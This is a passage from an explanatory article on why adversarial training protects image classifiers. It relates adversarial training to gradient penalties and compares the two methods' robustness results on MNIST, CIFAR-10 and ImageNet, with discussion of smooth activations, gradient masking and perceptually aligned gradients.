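This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, an older method that adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss to keep the weights small, with a constant $\lambda$ for its strength. But adversarial training subtracts its term from the margin, inside the loss, and this changes how hard the penalty pulls. Weight decay pulls on $\|w\|_1$ with the same force $\lambda$ for every image. The pull from adversarial training is

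$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+e^{\,m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}},$$

which fades as the margin grows. If $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is 0.96, the pull is $0.49\,\varepsilon$ for an image with a margin of 1 and only $0.006\,\varepsilon$ for one with a margin of 6. Once the classifier is confident enough to survive the attack, adversarial training mostly leaves its weights alone. If it can't reach large margins, the pull never fades, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training will then make a poor fit worse.

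They regarded weight decay as too pessimistic for deep networks as well, because it penalises damage that no single perturbation could do to every class and every hidden unit at once. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with a perturbation budget of 0.25. But an ℓ1 weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong, and left the network with more than 5% error on the training images.

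Weight decay gives linear classifiers some protection against adversarial examples. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, logistic regression trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM. On the same task, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports FGSM error rates of 43% with ℓ1 decay and 64% with ℓ2 decay, with an error rate of about 4% on clean images.

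The linear case also shows why an attack is so much worse than noise. Take again a classifier with 3,072 inputs, every weight of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, where the worst perturbation moves the score by about 0.96. If each pixel value instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The typical change, measured by its standard deviation, is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

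Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but one moves the score $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ times as far as random signs typically do. The effect of random signs would have to be about 14 standard deviations from its average to reach even a quarter of the maximum.

So training a network to tolerate random noise gives it very little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Without a defence, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each pixel lowered this only to 86.2%, while adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%.

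### An older idea

The penalty is about two decades older than its use against attacks. In the early 1990s, Drucker and LeCun added the squared size of the input gradient to the training loss because they expected a less sensitive network to be more accurate on new data. Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards through the layers. Their method, double backpropagation, runs it once to get the input gradient and again to find how the size of that gradient depends on the weights.

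The second pass was an obstacle when researchers returned to the idea as a defence. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), those who first tried it in 2014 had difficulty computing the full penalty and used approximations, such as penalising each layer separately. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for the full penalty and treats several versions of adversarial training as approximate ways to minimise it.

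By then, Lyu, Huang and Liang had published the general derivation in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015). They wrote training as choosing weights to minimise the maximum loss over perturbations, two years before Madry and colleagues popularised that form, and linearised the inner maximisation. For an ℓp budget, this gives a penalty on the ℓq norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. FGSM is the case $p = \infty$, which gives an ℓ1 penalty. They preferred $p = 2$ because the ℓ1 penalty does not treat all directions in pixel space equally and the ℓ∞ penalty penalises only the largest derivative.

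Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, connected double backpropagation with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which to first order adds a penalty of $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$ to the loss. Replacing FGSM with an ℓ2 attack changes the penalty to $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_2$, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify with double backpropagation. They also trained networks with adversarial examples and with the gradient penalty and found that the results matched closely, though they tested with a perturbation budget of about one brightness level.

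The match with double backpropagation is slightly loose, because Drucker and LeCun squared the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman derive the square by removing the fixed limit on the attack's size and instead subtracting $\|\delta\|^2/(2c)$ from the loss that the attacker maximises, where $c$ is a constant. An attack of length $t$ then gains at most $t\|g\|_* - t^2/(2c)$ to first order. The best length is $t = c\|g\|_*$, which gives a gain of $\frac{c}{2}\|g\|_*^2$. The squared penalty puts the most pressure on reducing the gradient norm for images where the loss is already steep, whereas an unsquared penalty puts equal pressure on every image.

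### What many attack steps penalise

The derivation so far describes an attacker who takes one step, but adversarial training usually uses PGD, which takes several. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved a related result for PGD in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. Their result concerns the Jacobian $J(x)$, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this table has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

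The input gradient is only one weighted sum of those rows. With the usual classification loss, the weight on each wrong class is the probability the network gives it, and the weight on the correct class is its probability minus 1. Suppose a network gives an image of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, 10% of being a dog and almost none of being a truck. The input gradient is then about 0.1 times the difference between the dog and cat rows. The truck row hardly contributes, so the truck score could change very steeply with the input without making the input gradient large.

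The operator norm is a more thorough measure. It is the largest change in the scores, measured in an ℓq norm, that a change of length 1 in an ℓp norm can produce:

$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|J(x)\,v\|_q.$$

Let $f(x)$ be the list of class scores and $J(x)$ its Jacobian, and suppose the attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, to maximise the distance $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_q$. If the network is exactly linear within this budget, then $f(x+\delta) - f(x) = J(x)\,\delta$, so the largest distance is $\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}$. Adding a multiple of this largest distance to the clean loss therefore penalises the operator norm of the Jacobian.

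Roth and colleagues' theorem establishes that the procedures match as well as the objectives. PGD passes repeatedly forwards and backwards through the network. So does the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a table of numbers amplifies most. The theorem proves that the two are equivalent under these conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear. Roth and colleagues assume ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.
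- The budget is so small that no unit switches between zero and non-zero anywhere within it.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between clean and attacked scores, and not the usual classification loss.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step discards the direction of the previous one.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are 1, 2 or ∞.

Adversarial training at 8/255 does not meet these conditions exactly. Roth and colleagues argue that it comes close, because in their adversarially trained networks the Jacobian was nearly constant across the whole training budget. Their ordinary network was much less linear, so the equivalence probably describes the end of adversarial training better than the beginning.

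The theorem also doesn't guarantee that PGD finds the worst perturbation. For an ℓ∞ attacker, computing the operator norm is NP-hard when $q$ is 1 or 2, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists think none exists. The norm is easy to compute when $q = \infty$, because it is then the largest ℓ1 norm of any row of the Jacobian. The ℓ1 norm is also the dual norm from the one-step derivation, but here it is applied to the gradient of the steepest class score instead of the loss. Roth and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the input gradient alone, like training on single-step attacks, should protect less well against PGD.

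### Why the gradients are large to begin with

If adversarial training helps by reducing the network's gradients with respect to its inputs, we still need to explain why those gradients are large in ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from linearity that the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this scaling by accounting for how networks are initialised.

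Networks usually start with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking too much as they pass through the layers. For a single unit connected to all $d$ pixels, with a weight variance of $1/d$, the typical score $w\cdot x$ is about as large as a typical pixel value, say 0.5. The average size of a weight is about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, so $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$. As the number of pixels increases, the typical score therefore stays about the same, while the attacker's effect on it grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

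A budget of 8/255 moves such a score by about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, and a change of about 3 brightness levels is enough to flip the sign of a score of 0.5. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the same budget moves the score by about 9.7, and a change of less than half a level is enough.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same $\sqrt{d}$ growth holds at the start of training for a wide range of deep ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent, and that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs whatever the weights. It does not cover networks with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNets, although the researchers expect the principle to extend to these networks. Starting with much smaller weights is not a solution, because the signal would fade in a deep network and training would fail.

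Training could in principle remove this steepness. To test whether it does, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, as expected, since copying pixels adds no information. But after ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks trained on larger images were easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually eliminated it.

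They also noticed that during training, the input gradient shrank on training images but grew on test images. They suggest that networks may drift back towards their initial steepness away from the images they have fitted.

### Networks that have never seen a photograph

Large gradients do not prove that adversarial examples exist, since the gradient could change before the attacker reaches a different answer. Theorists have ruled this out for several kinds of network with random weights. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, report that the first proofs covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The earliest, from 2020, applied only to networks in which each layer was narrower than the one before, and later work removed that restriction. Image classifiers are usually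 convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A proof for convolutional networks followed in 2025, but the perturbations it guaranteed were larger than necessary.

In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel showed that an even smaller change is enough, essentially the smallest possible. Their network chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95% over the random weights. The ℓ2 length of that step is at most a constant that does not depend on the size of the image. A typical image's ℓ2 length grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the step is a smaller fraction of the image when the image is larger.

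The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output at the original input is at most some constant $a$ in size, its gradient there has a length of at least $C$, and within a distance of $2a/C$ the gradient changes by at most $C/3$. Its length therefore stays above $2C/3$ in that region. If the output starts out positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ lowers it by at least

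$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a,$$

which takes it past zero. (The proof for a single step is more technical.)

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the layers do not widen too much from one to the next, and that the image is large enough for the third fact to hold. It also assumes a smooth version of the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the theorem holds for the ordinary ReLU too.

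These results matter for the features account because a random network hasn't been trained on any images or labels. It can't have learned useful features, so its sensitivity must come from its architecture and initial weights. A small, well-chosen change to the input can therefore alter a network's answer even if the network has learned no useful non-robust features.

But random networks are a limited model of the problem because they classify photographs no better than chance, so the attack only replaces one arbitrary answer with another. The puzzle is why networks that classify almost every ordinary photograph correctly misclassify near-copies of those photographs.

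Random steepness also fails to explain transfer. If two linear classifiers have 3,072 inputs and independent random weights of the usual size, the 8/255 change that moves the first score by 1.4 typically moves the second by 0.03, no more than random noise would. But adversarial examples made for one trained network often fool another, so training must make networks steep in shared directions. Any random steepness that remains after training would differ between networks and produce adversarial bugs.

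### Is high dimension to blame?

Another line of argument blames high-dimensional space itself, for every classifier and not only for neural networks. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit of this kind. They treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. An image from this class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$ of a misclassified point with probability at least

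$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the cube and is larger if they are concentrated in a small part of it. For an even spread and a budget of 1, the probability is at least 99.97% for any classifier and any number of pixels.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread over the cube. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a class of photographs occupies a tiny part of the cube, and $U$ may be so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the limit for real images, but give evidence that the number of pixels is not what matters.

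They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to ℓ2 changes of size $\varepsilon$, every classifier of the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable to changes of size $b\varepsilon$, and vice versa. This holds because a classifier can average each block to recover the original image, and averaging shrinks the ℓ2 norm of any change by at least a factor of $b$. The enlarged image's norm is also $b$ times as large, so the task is exactly as hard as before.

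Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. The 56 × 56 network withstood changes about twice as large as the 28 × 28 network did, and the size doubled again for the 112 × 112 network.

This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result for enlarged photographs, and a linear classifier shows how both results can arise. Within a block, all the pixels are equal in every training image, so only the sum of their weights affects the ordinary loss. Gradient descent then changes all the weights in a block by the same amount, so any random initial differences between them persist throughout training. These differences have no effect on a natural image, but an attacker who can change each pixel separately can exploit them. Adversarial training penalises $\|w\|_1$, which is smallest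 for a given sum when the weights in a block all have the same sign, so it removes weights that offset each other. In this example, the vulnerability comes from differences between weights that the training images don't determine, not from high dimension itself.

Dimension also doesn't explain why some datasets are harder to defend than others. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). Both datasets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with and without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads them more widely through the cube and lowers $U$. The features account could also explain it, since the thick strokes of a digit are hard to alter within a small budget, while photographs may contain many fainter patterns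 that predict the class. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because the datasets also differ in contrast, in background and in how hard their classes are to tell apart without any attack.

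## Does penalising the gradient alone make a network robust?

If adversarial training helps only by shrinking the input gradient, a network trained on clean images with a gradient penalty should be about as robust as an adversarially trained one. Early tests gave mixed results. In 2024, a gradient penalty on clean images came within 5 points of adversarial training on ImageNet, using a kind of network the earlier tests had not used.

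### Early tests

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts. They added $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images with a budget of 0.3. They then attacked each network with FGSM examples made for it and for the other networks.

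The penalised networks resisted transferred examples well, and at budgets above 0.3 they generally did better than the adversarially trained ones. They were more vulnerable to examples made for them, and those examples fooled all the other networks too. These results are weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows the network would use PGD rather than a single step. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose $\lambda$ by the network's accuracy on transferred examples, which favours the penalty in the test where it did best.

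In one of their measurements, the adversarially trained networks had input gradients about as large as those of ordinary networks. This seems to contradict the gradient account, but a budget of 0.3 is very large, and the linear approximation that turns adversarial training into a gradient penalty holds only for small budgets.

Finlay and Oberman ran a harder test in 2019. They estimated the size of the gradient by taking a short step and measuring how much the loss rose:

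$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

Here $d$ is a unit vector in the direction of the gradient, and $h = 0.01$ is the step length. This method avoids double backpropagation, which they found too slow for large networks. The network does see slightly altered images during training, but the step is only a twelfth of the average ℓ2 change that fooled their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For defence against ℓ∞ attacks, they penalised the squared ℓ1 norm in a similar way.

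They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and counted an image as robust only if all four attacks failed. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNeXt (a ResNet variant) with ReLU units.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
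| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

The penalty clearly improves robustness. It raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from almost nothing to 41.3%, in less than half the time adversarial training took. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 was 12.7 points ahead of the best penalised network at that perturbation size, though it lost more clean accuracy. The advantage of about 5 points that Finlay and Oberman report for adversarial training is for the network trained at 2/255, which beat both penalised networks on every measure of accuracy in the table.

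In the ℓ2 norm, the network with the strongest penalty was slightly more robust than the one adversarially trained at 8/255. The average change needed to fool it was 0.81, compared with 0.74. This comparison is biased towards the penalty, because the adversarially trained network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the penalised network had only 79.7% clean accuracy.

Adversarial training and the gradient penalty both made the networks' gradients much smaller. Finlay and Oberman measured the gradient of the highest wrong score minus the correct score. Its average ℓ2 length was 3.05 in the ordinary network, 0.40 after adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.35 with the strongest ℓ2 penalty. This supports the gradient account's claim that adversarial training shrinks a network's gradients, even though the penalty did not fully match adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks.

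Robustness was harder to achieve on ImageNet. On a ResNet-50, an ℓ2 penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels) from 9.8% to 47.2% against perturbations of size 2/255, but accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1% at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman did not have the computing time to train an ImageNet network adversarially, so they could not compare the two methods on this dataset.

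### A transformer trained on clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made that comparison with a Swin transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and learns how much each patch should draw on information from the others. The Swin version limits this exchange to small windows that shift from layer to layer. They used the base size and started from a network that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way, then trained it for 100 passes through the data to minimise

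$$0.8\,L(\theta,x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|_1,$$

with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. The constant $\sigma = 0.225$ is the standard deviation by which the software divides pixel values before they enter the network, so a change of $\varepsilon$ to the original image becomes a change of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ to the network's input.

This is the first-order approximation to adversarial training, except that the penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the loss instead of equal weight. To first order, this is equivalent to training against a budget of 6/255, although the network is tested at 4/255.

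For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially with three PGD steps at 4/255, using one of the strongest published recipes for ImageNet. AutoAttack gave the following results.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 s |
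| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 s |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, in 63% of the time per batch. Adversarial training with three attack steps needs eight forward or backward passes through the network for each batch, and the penalty needs five. At 1/255 the two methods were within half a point, but the adversarially trained network might have done better if it had been trained at a smaller budget. The gap grew at larger budgets but stayed below 10 points under PGD up to 32/255.

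Increasing the penalty weight to 1.4 and lowering the loss weight to 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The stronger penalty therefore made up only a small part of the difference.

On clean images, the average ℓ2 length of the input gradient was 28.7 after ordinary training and 0.31 after either kind of robust training. Networks with equally small gradients on average can evidently still differ by several points in robust accuracy, so this average does not fully determine robustness.

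FGSM training should be the method most similar to the penalty, because both depend on a linear approximation around the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin transformer with FGSM, starting each step from a random point within the budget. It was slightly less robust than the penalised network for the first 43 passes through the data, and then its robustness collapsed. By pass 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.8% under PGD with 100 steps. The penalised network's robustness did not collapse, even though it was trained without attacked images.

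A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. With a ResNet-18 variant and a budget of 8/255, the penalised network had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for the adversarially trained one. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, with 77.7% against 69.8%. However, Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network had 83.7% clean accuracy on the same dataset, so the gap under AutoAttack may be small partly because the adversarially trained baseline was weak.

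### Why ReLU networks had failed

Several researchers had tried almost the same penalty on ImageNet without matching adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that these attempts fell short because of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input to produce its output. Most older image networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Swin transformers use GELU, which has a similar shape but is smooth at zero.

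They took a ResNet-50 trained with ReLU and made copies in which they replaced every ReLU with either GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. Because the replacement destroyed the networks' accuracy, they briefly retrained every version, including the one with ReLU. They then trained each version for 50 passes through the data, once with the penalty and once adversarially.

| Activation | Penalty: clean accuracy | Penalty: robust accuracy | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: robust accuracy |
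|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points when the network was trained with the gradient penalty, and by 1 point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also did badly on clean images, so the training itself had failed. With smooth activations, the penalty came within 3 points of adversarial training, so its good result does not depend on transformers.

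A network with one unit shows what goes wrong. Let its output be $v\,\phi(wx+b)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function, $w$ and $v$ are weights and $b$ is a constant that training can adjust. The slope of the output with respect to the input is

$$v\,w\,\phi'(wx+b).$$

With ReLU, $\phi'$ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A small change in $b$ nearly always leaves the slope unchanged, so the penalty's gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, even when a larger change would switch the unit off. Gradient descent on the penalty can lower the slope only by shrinking $v$ and $w$, which also shrinks the output the network needs for classification. With GELU, $\phi'$ falls gradually, from about 1.08 when $wx+b = 1$ to 0.5 at zero and −0.08 at −1, so gradient descent can also reduce the slope by adjusting $b$.

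The penalty can also miss steepness in a ReLU network. If a unit is off for a clean image but very close to switching on, its slope there is exactly zero and adds nothing to the penalty, although a tiny change to the image would turn the unit on and raise the output. Adversarial training can correct the problem because it computes the loss on the attacked image, where the unit is already on. A GELU unit has a nonzero slope on both sides of zero, so the penalty can usually account for the rise at the clean image.

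Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give the more general reason that a ReLU network's gradient is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent on a function of that gradient is not guaranteed to work. They also found that the gradient's size changes drastically at the start of training, and that even smooth networks failed if the learning rate started too high or did not adapt to each weight.

The penalty can still work with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman obtained useful robustness with it on CIFAR-10. Their penalty may have been easier to minimise, or the task less demanding. Still, the comparison shows that the earlier failures on ImageNet, which had looked like strong evidence against the gradient account, did not test it. Researchers had not managed to minimise the penalty without ruining the network, so they could not measure how robust a network with small gradients would be.

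*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) includes smooth activations among the methods for reducing curvature, meaning how fast the input gradient changes as the input changes. It aims to stabilise attributions, which are maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction, rather than keep the prediction itself correct under attack. It notes that the benefit for vision transformers is unclear because they already use smooth activations.

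### Ruling out gradient masking

Training a network to have small gradients may well cause gradient masking. The usual classification loss increases this risk because its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If a network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the loss hardly changes near the image, even if the class scores change steeply. A network could therefore lower the penalty by becoming overconfident.

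Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 withstood a 10-step PGD attack on 0.25% of ImageNet images. The ℓ1 norm of its gradient averaged 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, so the tiny gradients had probably stopped PGD from finding changes that would fool it.

They ran several checks on the penalised Swin transformer:

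- Doubling the steps of every attack in AutoAttack except the gradient-free Square Attack, from 100 to 200, raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08.
- Examples made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% under PGD aimed at it directly. If its gradients had misled PGD, the transferred examples might have worked better.
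- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, and it levelled off as PGD took more steps.

These checks make masking an unlikely explanation for most of the 51.6%. Finlay and Oberman had also used a gradient-free attack and found that PGD was the strongest of their four attacks on most images. They added a test that does not depend on attacks, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the smoothed classifier provably gives the same answer for every input within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image. At a distance of 0.25, this guaranteed the correct answer for 53% of CIFAR-10 images with a penalised network and 10% with an ordinary one. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network itself, but this result would be hard to explain if the penalty had only hidden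 the gradients.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the ImageNet result or published criticism of it. The nearest later work, *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* (2025), tests a different penalty, applied only to the high-frequency part of the input gradient, which alternates rapidly from one pixel to the next. It reports more than double the robustness of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD. An improvement under PGD alone would not rule out masking, and a CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about ImageNet. The central figure of 51.6% therefore comes from one research group, although the group has published its code.

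### Why the gradients of robust networks look like images

The input gradient has one value for every pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network, the picture looks like static. Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2018 that after adversarial training it shows the outline and parts of the object. The difference becomes clearer when researchers repeatedly adjust an image along the gradient to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network, the image usually just becomes grainy, while with a robust one it begins to look like the chosen class. Researchers call the robust network's gradients perceptually aligned.

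Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen something similar with their gradient penalty in 2017. They asked 11 people to label digits that an attack had altered until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST, people agreed with that answer for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network and 2.0% of those made with an ordinary one. The figures for SVHN were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it suggested that an attacker has to make more meaningful changes to fool a penalised network.

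Networks can show the effect without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, and the penalised Swin transformer shows it too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the logarithm of a network's sensitivity to each pixel and the logarithm of the edge strength there. The correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary network, which was most sensitive in the flat parts of an image, and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks.

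Both accounts can explain why a robust network's gradient resembles an image. On the features account, the gradient shows which patterns a network relies on. An ordinary network relies on many faint patterns that people cannot interpret, while a robust one has to use shapes that people recognise. On the gradient account, the penalty removes any sensitivity the network does not need for classification. The remaining sensitivity lies along directions in which real images differ, so the gradient looks like an image.

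Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the second explanation more precise. At any image, they split the gradient of a class score $f$ into a part along the image manifold, the thin surface near which natural images lie, and a part $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. Now add a small random change $u$ whose entries are independent with variance $s^2$. To first order, the score changes by $\nabla f\cdot u$, so the average squared change is $s^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If we keep only the part of $u$ that leaves the manifold, it is $s^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The share of the network's sensitivity that lies off the manifold is therefore

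$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. A network is insensitive to changes that leave the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along it.

This nearly restates the effect, so it still doesn't explain why robust training should make a network insensitive specifically to changes off the manifold. Gradient penalties and attack budgets apply equally to directions on and off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the classification loss, because it depends only on real images.

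In a linear classifier, ordinary training leaves sensitivity off the manifold in place and a gradient penalty removes it, just as with the random differences between weights within a block of the enlarged digits. The penalty also pushes the weights that separate the classes toward zero, but the classification loss counteracts this.

A gradient along the manifold could still highlight irrelevant content, such as the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the label, from the distractor, the part that is statistically independent of it. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that gives every class its true probability, has no distractor component. For example, if the background of a photograph is unrelated to whether it shows a cat or a dog, changing the background should not change the probability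 of "cat". The proof needs a probability distribution that also covers points off the manifold, so they use one from models that remove noise from images. The distinction also fails when backgrounds predict the class, as they often do in large datasets.

In their experiments, networks trained with PGD, a gradient penalty or randomised smoothing were all less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. The less sensitive they were to changes off it, the more their gradients resembled those of a generative model, which learns what images look like rather than how to classify them.

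The penalised networks have image-like gradients even though they were trained without attacked images. These results make such gradients weak evidence for either account over the other. They also count against inferring that adversarial training must teach a network about visible objects in a way that flattening cannot.

### Direction without a penalty on size

If robustness makes gradients look like images, training a network to have image-like gradients might make it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term for each class $t$ to the ordinary loss:

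$$1 - \frac{\nabla_x f_t(x)\cdot g_t(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_t(x)\|_2\,\|g_t(x)\|_2}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the score of class $t$ and $g_t(x)$ is a target direction. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its target. Doubling the gradient doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the term depends only on the gradient's direction and does not directly constrain its size.

They tried several targets, the simplest of which points from the image towards a representative $r_t$ of class $t$, such as the average of its training images or the nearest training image from that class. A more sophisticated target uses directions from a diffusion model. Training with these targets on clean images alone produced networks far more robust than ordinary ones. Ganz and colleagues describe the robustness as comparable to that of adversarial training, and better when training data were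 scarce. Adding the term to two forms of adversarial training improved their robust accuracy by up to 2.24 and 5.25 points respectively. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the gains were small on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

The class-average target has a simple interpretation. One set of scores that satisfies it perfectly is

$$f_t(x) = -\frac{a}{2}\,\|x-r_t\|_2^2,$$

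because its gradient is $a(r_t - x)$ for any positive constant $a$. A classifier with these scores picks the class whose average image is nearest. It would not be very accurate on photographs, but to fool it an attacker must move the image towards the average of another class, which takes a relatively large change. The alignment term pulls a deep network towards this crude, robust classifier, and the ordinary loss keeps it accurate.

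Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its class gradients with a target that doesn't depend on the class: a map of the edges in the image, calculated from the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. At each training step, they chose one class at random for each image, favouring those to which the network assigned higher probabilities. The resulting Swin transformer had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 on ImageNet. That is 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, achieved without attacked images or a penalty on the size of the gradient.

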